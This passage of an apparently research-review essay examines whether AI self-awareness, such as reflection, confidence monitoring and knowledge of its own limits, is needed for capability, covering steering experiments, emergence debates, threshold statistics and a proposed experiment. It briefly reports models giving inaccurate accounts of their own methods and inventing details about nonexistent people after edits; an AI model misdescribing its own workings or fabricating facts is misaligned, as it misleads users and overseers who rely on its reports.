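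Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied reflection without editing the models' activity. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

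The researchers then tried stopping one model, Qwen3-8B, early. A small network detected possible answers, and another used the question to determine whether to stop at the first answer or allow two more. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 5 points on the harder AIME 2025.

Checking can be useful even when it mostly confirms a model's first answers, because if those answers are usually right, even a perfect checker will find few errors. The share of errors that checking removes is a more informative measure. When Kang and colleagues always stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it got 19.1% of the problems wrong, compared with 15.3% when it carried on. Reflection after the first answer therefore removed about a fifth of its errors. That is a modest gain for 30% of the tokens, but it could be well worthwhile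 in a task where errors have serious consequences.

### Why the results differ

The largest gains from extra reflection came in models that had rarely reflected before. Zhu and colleagues found signs of reflection in only 0.6% of the smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers, whereas reflection already made up 23% to 36% of the DeepSeek-R1 Llama model's reasoning. Adding more reflection to models that already reflect often is mostly wasteful. When Yan and colleagues strengthened reflection in the 14-billion-parameter model, its GSM8k answers nearly tripled in length and its accuracy fell slightly.

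Suppression also lowers scores less in larger models, at least on easy problems. In three DeepSeek-R1 models that differ mainly in size, the strongest suppression lowered GSM8k scores by 1.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 at 7 billion and 0.1 at 14 billion. But the largest model already answered 95% of GSM8k correctly, and harder tests showed a drop that GSM8k didn't.

As Yan and colleagues adjusted the edit in equal steps from strong suppression of reflection to moderate promotion, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 82.1% to 84.5%, 86.0% and 86.9%. Each step improved accuracy less than the one before, and the last also added about 2,000 tokens per question. If written reflection counts as a form of self-awareness, this supports the view that capability increases gradually with self-awareness. A minimum level could still exist, because even the strongest suppression left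 some reflection. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 15% of the remaining reasoning on GSM8k was reflective.

Yan and colleagues found more reflection on hard questions, while Kang and colleagues found more on easy ones, probably because they define reflection differently. If a model notices a mistake halfway through a proof, Yan's team counts the correction as reflection, but Kang's team counts it as part of reaching the first answer. Kang's results therefore show that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but they don't show how much a model gains from catching errors as it works.

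Yan and colleagues also compared easy and hard questions within MATH-500. Suppressing reflection lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8% on easy questions, from 60.0% to 53.2% on medium ones, and only from 12.5% to 12.3% on hard ones. They infer that reflection doesn't help much on the hard questions. But they sorted the questions by the model's accuracy over ten normal runs. If the same runs supplied the "before" figures, some questions counted as hard only because the model had been unlucky, and its score on those would tend to rise in new runs, which could hide a real loss from suppression.

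### Whether "wait" is a sign of self-monitoring

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a model is monitoring itself when it writes "wait" or rechecks its answer. The model may only have learned that such words often appear in this kind of text.

Some evidence suggests that reflection responds to uncertainty. Yan and colleagues measured how widely the Llama model spread its probability over possible next tokens, a rough measure of its uncertainty about what to write. The spread was slightly greater just before a reflection than before other steps. If the values follow bell curves, the spread before a randomly chosen reflection would be greater than the spread before a randomly chosen other step about 61% of the time.

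They also trained a classifier to predict, from the model's activity along the reflection direction, whether its final answer was right. The AUROC was 0.85 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the Llama model, but only 0.56, barely above chance, for QwQ, the largest model. Reflection is therefore linked to a signal of likely error in some models, though not in all.

Keywords are a poor guide to where a model begins to reflect. When Yan and colleagues had another model judge which steps began a reflection, it confirmed only 65% of the steps they had labelled by keyword, and the keywords missed 41% of the reflections the judge found. The steering direction seems to depend less on particular words, since steering with a direction based on the judge's labels gave similar results.

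Chang and colleagues found that words with no obvious connection to doubt could work at least as well as "Wait". Qwen2.5-3B corrected the flawed solutions 46% of the time with "Then" and 36% with "Wait". In Gemma3-4B, "Furthermore" did as well as "Wait". Perhaps any word that keeps the model working gives it another chance to reach the right answer, whether or not it has noticed a mistake.

Context can also produce reflection. Zhu and colleagues raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's rate of reflection from 0.6% to 18.6% by giving it the beginning of a reasoning trace from a model that reflects constantly. They see this as evidence of a latent ability to reflect. The increase could also be imitation, since a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given.

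Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, looked for self-monitoring in the way a model uses its own reasoning. In correct solutions, the model's attention usually moved steadily forward through the reasoning as it wrote the answer, while returning often to key steps. Human judges saw this pattern in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. Steering the model towards the pattern raised accuracy by up to 2.6%. Chen and colleagues compare the pattern to metacognition, but a person copying out clear notes would read them in much the same way, so it may not be evidence of self-monitoring. They also derived the steering direction by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so it may reflect other differences between good and bad reasoning.

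### Side effects and backups

An edit aimed at reflection also changes other things. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Yan and colleagues tested, strong suppression of reflection cut the average GSM8k solution by 372 tokens labelled as reflection and 337 tokens of other text. Some of that other text was probably reflection that their keywords missed, but the edit may also have shortened the model's ordinary reasoning. If so, shorter reasoning would explain part of any fall in accuracy.

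A model can also find another way to do what an edit was meant to prevent. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing "wait" when the models gave the word a low probability. They had found that these low-probability uses often introduce a check that only confirms earlier work. In five models, the change shortened answers by 8.4% to 18.7% with little effect on accuracy. The models could still begin a check with other words, such as "let me double-check", and Liu and colleagues think this is how necessary reflections survived.

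A model might also check its work without writing anything down. Suppressing written reflection doesn't remove the internal signal of likely error, and the model could still use that signal to choose its next step. The small losses in the larger models therefore show that these models can do without much of their written reflection, but they may still need self-monitoring.

### Editing a model's knowledge of its limits

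Knowing whether one has heard of something is a simpler form of self-knowledge, and easier to isolate. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features, to look for features that distinguished the two groups. One feature was active for familiar names of all four kinds, such as Michael Jordan, and another for unfamiliar names, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

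Editing these features changed whether the model answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown items, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

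Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch this refusal off. When the researchers activated these features for a made-up person, Michael Batkin, the model consistently claimed that he played chess. The same error in self-knowledge can cause a false answer without any editing if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

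These are some of the clearest demonstrations that a model uses information about its own knowledge, but the edits may change more than that information. Models retrieve facts about a person with attention heads that attend to the name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend to it less. A steered model might therefore decline to answer because it can't retrieve the facts, rather than because it wrongly classifies the person as unknown. The edits were also large, about twice the size of the model's total activity at that layer. For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same strength, which controls for the size of the edit but not for its effects on fact retrieval.

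When researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an item, the edits moved its answer in the expected direction, though strengthening the "known" feature had only a slight effect. They caution that this kind of awareness of what it knows may be specific to recalling facts.

One feature inside the model predicted which of its answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active for news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It seems to represent missing information in general, including information the model itself lacks, so it isn't a dedicated self-model.

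#### Whether a benchmark would notice

Ferrando and colleagues' main experiments measured refusals, attention and stated certainty, and Anthropic's account describes individual examples. Neither source reports how the edits affected general ability, and an ordinary benchmark might be misleading. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and declines the other 30. The table shows how two edits would change its score, assuming every invented answer is wrong.

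| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Treats everything as known | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Treats everything as unknown | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Many benchmarks count only correct answers. On such a test, a model that had lost the ability to recognise its limits would score as well as before, and a model that declined every question would score zero even if it could still recall the answers. To find out whether this self-knowledge supports capability, researchers need tasks that penalise wrong answers more than unanswered questions. They also need to make the model attempt every question to check that it can still recall what it learned.

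### Changing beliefs about itself and training text

None of these edits changes a model's general beliefs about itself, such as which model it is or how it solves problems. Models hold false beliefs of this kind even without editing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two parallel calculations, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. It evidently doesn't need an accurate description of its own method to add correctly.

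A direct experiment would give a model a false belief about its own ability, either through training or in its system prompt. It would then test the model on ordinary benchmarks and on tasks where it must decide whether to do the work itself or hand it over. If the belief affects only these decisions, the model should solve problems as well as before but hand over the wrong ones. The experiment would also need a control, in which another copy of the model has the same false belief about a different system, because the extra text or training might affect performance regardless of its subject.

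Researchers can also change the text from which a model learns. Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection in training sets of model-written maths solutions. They cut the solutions off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of tokens the same. Two models scored about 4 points higher on average when trained on the sets with the most reflection than when trained on those with the least. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later reflection.

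Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions showed the models more ways of approaching each problem. If so, text that looks like self-checking helped mainly by teaching mathematics. Adding more examples in which a solution corrects its own mistake made no consistent difference to accuracy and didn't make the models better at recovering from errors. After a wrong answer, their next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, however many such examples they had seen.

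A similar experiment on self-knowledge would remove text about AI from a model's training data. Variengien suspects that models base their picture of themselves largely on text about older models, so the removal might leave a model with no such picture, or with a less misleading one. But models also learn programming, statistics and logic from text about AI. To separate the effect of losing self-knowledge from the effect of losing technical material, researchers would have to train a comparison model with the text about AI left in and an equal amount of other technical text on similar subjects removed. They would also have to test what each model knew about itself, because later training as an assistant could restore much of what was lost.

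## How a minimal level could be defined and estimated

Most experiments so far have compared systems with and without some form of self-awareness, or with slightly more and slightly less of it. To find a minimum, researchers would have to vary the amount over a wide range. They would also have to decide what to vary, what scale to measure it on, and which task the minimum applies to.

Because "self-awareness" covers several capacities, each would need its own minimum. Li and colleagues point out that existing tests often mix distinct forms of awareness or don't specify which one they measure.

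The capacities also have no common scale. Researchers measure confidence monitoring with the AUROC and introspection with detection rates, and nobody knows which detection rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. Even for a single capacity, stretching part of the scale can make a steady rise look sudden, or a sudden rise look steady. If every system below a certain level fails, stretching the scale doesn't change that, because the systems stay in the same order, but a change in the steepness of a curve might disappear.

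Different tasks also need different amounts of self-awareness, so any minimum applies to one capacity in one kind of system doing one task to a stated standard.

### What a threshold would look like on a graph

"Threshold" could refer to any of three patterns on a graph that plots each system's performance against how much of one capacity it has.

If there is a *necessary minimum*, every system below that level fails, while systems above it may succeed or may fail for other reasons. The upper left of the graph is therefore empty, though points can fill the lower right.

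With a *step*, average performance stays roughly level as the capacity increases, then rises steeply over a narrow range and levels off again. Systems below the step may still succeed sometimes. In a milder version, the slope changes without a jump, so each extra unit of the capacity starts to add either more or less to performance than before.

A *practical minimum* applies when the curve rises smoothly and has no special point. Someone decides how large an improvement is worth having, and the minimum is the point where the curve reaches that level. Another user could choose a different level and get a different minimum.

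Only a necessary minimum would support the claim that self-awareness is required, because people who think it helps by degrees can accept a practical minimum for every task.

### How accurate a self-check has to be

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. It scores 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 if it abstains. Phua's *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* uses the same scoring for bets. A self-check approves or rejects each answer, and the model abstains when its answer is rejected. The check has accuracy q, meaning that it approves a share q of the right answers and rejects a share q of the wrong ones.

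Average score without the check: 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

Average score with the check: 0.70q − 0.30(1 − q) = q − 0.30

Gain from the check: (q − 0.30) − 0.40 = q − 0.70

The check helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time. A check that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, but using it lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.30. In 100 questions, it would discard 28 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

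Now suppose each error costs 3 points. Answering everything scores 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so a model without a check does better to abstain every time and score 0. With the check, it scores

0.70q − 0.90(1 − q) = 1.60q − 0.90

This is above 0 when q is greater than 0.90/1.60, or 0.5625. The minimum has fallen although the model hasn't changed.

If the model is right with probability p and loses c points for each error, the minimum accuracy is the larger of p and c(1 − p), divided by their sum. For the model that is right 70% of the time, this gives the following minimums.

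| Cost of an error | Best policy without a check | Score without a check | Minimum accuracy of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always answer | 0.70 | None; even a perfect check adds nothing |
| 1 | Always answer | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2.33 | Either | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Always abstain | 0 | 0.5625 |
| 10 | Always abstain | 0 | 0.81 |

The minimum level of self-awareness is lowest when answering every question and abstaining from every question score about the same, because even weak evidence can then change which option is better. When errors are penalized very heavily, the model should answer only if its check on its own answers can catch nearly all of them.

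The minimum also depends on the model's accuracy. If each error loses 1 point, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a check that is right more than 90% of the time. The minimum could therefore rise across generations of models simply because better models make fewer errors for the check to catch.

None of these figures is a necessary minimum for doing the task, since a model without a check can still score 0.40 with a 1-point penalty per error. There is a necessary minimum only for a given target score. To average 0.50, the model needs a check with an accuracy of 0.80. But a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly also averages 0.50 without a check, so better problem-solving can substitute for self-awareness here.

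#### Why a graded signal has no sharp minimum

The yes/no check has a sharp minimum because it treats all rejected answers alike. A model with finely graded confidence estimates can abstain on only the few answers it rates least likely to be right. When a wrong answer loses 1 point, abstaining raises the expected score whenever an answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

The next table compares the yes/no check with the graded version for the same model. It assumes that the strength of the signal follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The yes/no check sets its cutoff halfway between the two curves, while the graded version abstains only when abstaining is better than answering.

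| Type-2 AUROC of the signal | Accuracy as a yes/no check | Gain per question, yes/no | Gain per question, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.55 | None | 0.00001 |
| 0.64 | 0.60 | None | 0.004 |
| 0.76 | 0.69 | None | 0.047 |
| 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.073 | 0.106 |
| 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.141 | 0.161 |

In the third row, the signal is useless as a yes/no check but adds almost 0.05 points per question when the model uses it in full. With bell curves, an answer is always probably wrong at some level of doubt, even if that level is rare. Any signal better than chance therefore brings some gain, though the gain can be far too small to notice.

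The minimum is therefore a practical one that depends on the gain someone wants. Gaining at least 0.05 points per question requires an AUROC of about 0.77, and gaining at least 0.10 requires about 0.85. There would be a sharp minimum if the signal were never strong enough to indicate that an answer was more likely wrong than right.

The table also shows that the curve's shape depends on the choice of scale. The graded gains climb more and more steeply when plotted against the AUROC, but from the second row on they rise almost in a straight line when plotted against the distance between the two bell curves.

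### Steps created by scoring

A long task can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent can complete it only by getting every step right.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Success on each step rises by about the same amount both times, but success on the whole job first rises by 24 percentage points and then by more than 55. If self-awareness steadily improved an agent's success on each step, a researcher who counted only finished jobs might conclude that the agent had crossed a threshold.

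The jump is real and commercially valuable to someone who needs jobs finished, but it is not evidence that the agent works differently above a certain level of self-awareness.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes two general ways that measurement can create an apparent threshold. When a test turns a continuous score into a pass or fail, the result can jump from 0 to 1 even though the score changes smoothly. Averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce a threshold that isn't there in either group. The account recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and then using interventions such as ablation to look for a mechanism.

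*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a more specific test. Researchers score the same results both as pass or fail and with a continuous measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They fit a curve to the continuous scores below the apparent threshold and use it to predict where the pass/fail score should jump. If the jump comes where they predicted, the pass/fail scoring explains it. If the continuous measure jumps as well, the change is probably in the model.

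#### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated the same problem with model size. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared under smoother measures.

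More recent evidence suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that certain abilities appear only once a model's training error falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures. It also describes a rival explanation by Lu and colleagues, in which supposedly new abilities combine older ones, such as memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly between ways of generalising during training. The switches still appeared when the researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, although performance on ten common datasets stayed stable.

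Smooth scores can also mislead. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden improvements are common during training, but that averaging the error over all the data hides them. When they separated the data into groups whose errors changed together, they found breakthroughs in arithmetic and in English that the overall curve didn't show. A researcher looking for a threshold in self-awareness would therefore need to examine each kind of task separately, as well as the average.

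#### Thresholds in the odds of success

Jumps may also come from chance differences between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, because some models had learned a general method and others had not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped when it switched from one cluster to the other. A researcher who trained one model at each size could have seen either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

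The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so pass/fail scoring hadn't created them. The researchers found a similar pattern in a half-billion-parameter language model after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times on each of several data mixtures. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they couldn't follow the format. At 10%, the versions split into two clusters. Above 20%, all of them scored at least as well as random guessing.

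The smallest models that learned the general method in the addition experiment had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This was well below the size at which most models succeeded. If self-awareness works in the same way, the lowest level at which any system succeeds could be much lower than the level at which success becomes likely.

Finding that lowest level takes many runs. If 20% of training runs at a given level would succeed, researchers need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

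### Estimating a threshold from existing models

The easiest approach would be to collect self-awareness and capability scores from existing models and look for a threshold. Two statistical methods could find one, but neither can show that self-awareness causes differences in capability.

#### Segmented regression

Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, give the formula, which amounts to

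Y = β₀ + β₁z + β₂(z − ψ), with the last term counted only when z is above ψ

Here z would be a model's self-awareness score, Y its predicted capability and ψ the breakpoint. The slope is β₁ below the breakpoint and β₁ + β₂ above it. Suppose β₀ is 0, β₁ is 2, β₂ is −1.5 and ψ is 40. A model with a self-awareness score of 30 then has a predicted capability of 2 × 30 = 60, and a model with a score of 60 has a predicted capability of 2 × 60 − 1.5 × (60 − 40) = 90. Software tries many breakpoints, picks the one that fits best and tests whether the change in slope could be due to chance.

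The meaning of the bend depends on its direction. A flat line that starts to rise would suggest that self-awareness helps only above some level. A rising line that flattens, as in this example, would suggest that models eventually have enough self-awareness that more of it adds little. Because the two lines must meet, the method can't represent a sudden jump.

Psychologists have used this method to test the decades-old claim that creativity requires a minimum level of intelligence, often put at an IQ of 120. Their results show how unstable such estimates can be. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, analysed 9,358 Chinese students and found no significant breakpoint at 120. The best single breakpoint was about 102, and the bent line fit only slightly better than a straight one on a standard measure that penalises complexity (33,634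 against 33,636, where lower is better). They cite an earlier study of Chinese children that put the breakpoint at about 109. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* applied three methods to data from two studies and found no compelling evidence of any threshold. Data from more than 9,000 people did not settle where a threshold is, or whether there is one, so data from a few dozen AI models won't either.

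A shared source of error can also create a false breakpoint. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated 400 people whose true intelligence and creativity were unrelated. They multiplied both scores for each person by the same number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1, to represent problems such as illness or low motivation. A significant breakpoint appeared at a measured IQ of 120, with a correlation of 0.32 between the two scores below it and no significant correlation above it.

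A language model that can't follow the answer format, or refuses too many questions, will score badly on tests of both self-awareness and capability. A few such models could produce a breakpoint even if the two abilities were unrelated.

#### Necessary condition analysis

Segmented regression describes average performance, but a necessary minimum concerns the best performance possible at each level. Dul (2016) developed a method for this in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*. It plots the possible requirement on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, then draws a ceiling line along the upper-left edge of the points, with few or no cases above it. The effect size is the area above the line divided by the area of the whole plot, and Dul calls an effect size of 0.5 or more very large.

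In one of Dul's examples, 108 sales representatives took a personality test and their supervisors rated their ability to sell. Ambition explained only 7% of the variation in the ratings, but almost no one with low ambition was rated highly. The ceiling line put the minimum ambition score for a rating of 4 at 30. About 80% of the representatives had that much ambition, but only about 10% achieved the rating, so ambition appeared necessary but far from sufficient. The minimum rose with the rating. Expressed as percentages of the observed range, a sales rating of 60% required an ambition score of 17%, a rating of 80% required 42%, and the top rating required 67%. Ratings below 40% had no minimum.

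This comes closer to what people mean when they call self-awareness a prerequisite, and a researcher could produce the same kind of table for AI models. As a precedent, *Metacognition in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* describes a study by Luther and colleagues which concluded that patients below a minimum level of metacognition can't be highly motivated. In *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, Sorjonen and Melin (2019) say the study used necessary condition analysis, a method they criticize.

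An empty corner can appear even if self-awareness contributes nothing to capability. Suppose the scores of 18 models are evenly spaced along a rising straight line because larger models score higher on everything. The empty corner would then cover 53% of the plot, a very large effect by Dul's standard.

The corner can also be empty because few models were likely to land there. Sorjonen and Melin note that this happens when most cases score high on the supposed requirement and low on the outcome. Suppose 10% of models have low self-awareness, 10% succeed at a very hard job, and the two are unrelated. Only 1% of models would be expected to have low self-awareness and succeed, so a sample of 18 would have an 83% chance of including none. Significance tests are of limited help, because Sorjonen and Melin found that even a very weak necessity effect is almost always significant unless the sample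 is very small. The ceiling line also depends on the few cases nearest to it, so one badly measured model can change the estimated minimum.

Dul uses storks to show that the method can't establish cause. Across a set of regions, high numbers of human births occurred only where many storks nested, with an effect size of 0.73. But regions with more people have both more births and more tall buildings for storks to nest on. To test for cause, Dul proposes a randomised experiment that takes cases with the supposed requirement, removes it from half of them, and checks whether the outcome disappears.

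### A full experiment

Researchers can carry out Dul's experiment on AI systems and can remove the capacity gradually. The design proposed below draws on the methods and failures of the earlier studies. It tests confidence monitoring because this capacity has an established measure and an obvious use.

Researchers would measure the Type-2 AUROC among questions of similar difficulty, so that a model couldn't score well just by knowing which questions are hard. They would use different questions from those in the main tasks. They would also use several prompts, because a single prompt can miss a capacity the model has. They would plot performance on the main tasks against the measured AUROC rather than the intended strength of the edit.

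To see how a model's performance depends on its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers would need to test at least five levels of that ability: two below normal, the normal level and two above. Seven would be better, because detecting a bend takes several points on each side of it. To weaken the ability, researchers could find the internal signal that predicts whether an answer is right, and replace a third, two thirds or all of it with the signal from another question of similar difficulty. The signal would keep its normal range but carry less information about the current answer. To strengthen the ability, they could train copies of the model for different lengths of time to judge their own answers, as Yang and colleagues did with little effect on problem-solving. Raising or lowering all of a model's confidence wouldn't work, because that changes how willing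 it is to answer without changing how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

A sham edit works like a placebo. It is the same size as the real edit but shouldn't affect the capacity being tested. To match the weakened versions, researchers would swap an equally large but unrelated part of the model's activity. To match the strengthened versions, they would train other copies for the same time to predict a different model's successes on the same questions. They would attribute only the difference in results between real and sham edits to self-knowledge.

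Before starting, the researchers would list the tasks that should need the capacity. These could include deciding which jobs to hand to a helper, answering questions where wrong answers lose points, and choosing which steps of a long job to recheck when there is time for only a few. Other tasks should not need it, such as answering every question once with no option to abstain, or working with an outside checker that flags every mistake. If performance on these other tasks also fell, the edit would have damaged the model more generally. Researchers would score long jobs both as a whole and step by step to catch false thresholds.

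The task that penalizes errors allows an extra check. Researchers can calculate the best possible score at each dose from how often the model is right and how well its signal separates right from wrong answers. A model that scores below this has self-knowledge it isn't using, so a flat curve for that model wouldn't show that self-knowledge is useless.

Researchers would then retrain the version with no usable signal on the tasks, keeping the edit in place. They would also train at least 14 small models from scratch at each level, with the signal blocked. After both kinds of training, they would measure the AUROC again. If performance recovered while the AUROC stayed near 0.5, the model would have found another way to do the task. The claim that the capacity is required would be much stronger if performance recovered only when the AUROC did.

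The views predict different results on the tasks that should need the capacity.

| View | Weaker signal | Stronger signal | Retraining without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Performance collapses below some level | Little change if the model is already above the minimum | Performance recovers only if the capacity returns |
| Helps by degrees | Performance declines steadily | Performance rises, perhaps by less each time | Partial recovery |
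| Results from capability | No particular loss predicted | No particular gain predicted | The capacity may return as the model's ability grows |
| Unnecessary | No loss, or one that training can repair | Possibly some gain | Full recovery without the capacity |

To test whether self-awareness results from capability, researchers would train further copies on problem-solving alone and check whether their AUROC rose too. If it did, and the edits had also changed performance, self-awareness would both result from capability and contribute to it.

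The experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. If an agent succeeds about half the time, researchers would need about 1,570 tasks at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. They would need fewer if they reused the same tasks at every dose. With 64 tasks, the number of blocked command-line tasks in Chen and colleagues' study, they could reliably detect only changes of about 25 points.

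Even a clear step in performance would only narrow the threshold to a range at first. If agents failed at an AUROC of 0.60 and succeeded at 0.70, the threshold could be anywhere between them. Researchers would then test more doses in that range, and repeat the experiment with different error costs and a different model to see whether the threshold moved.
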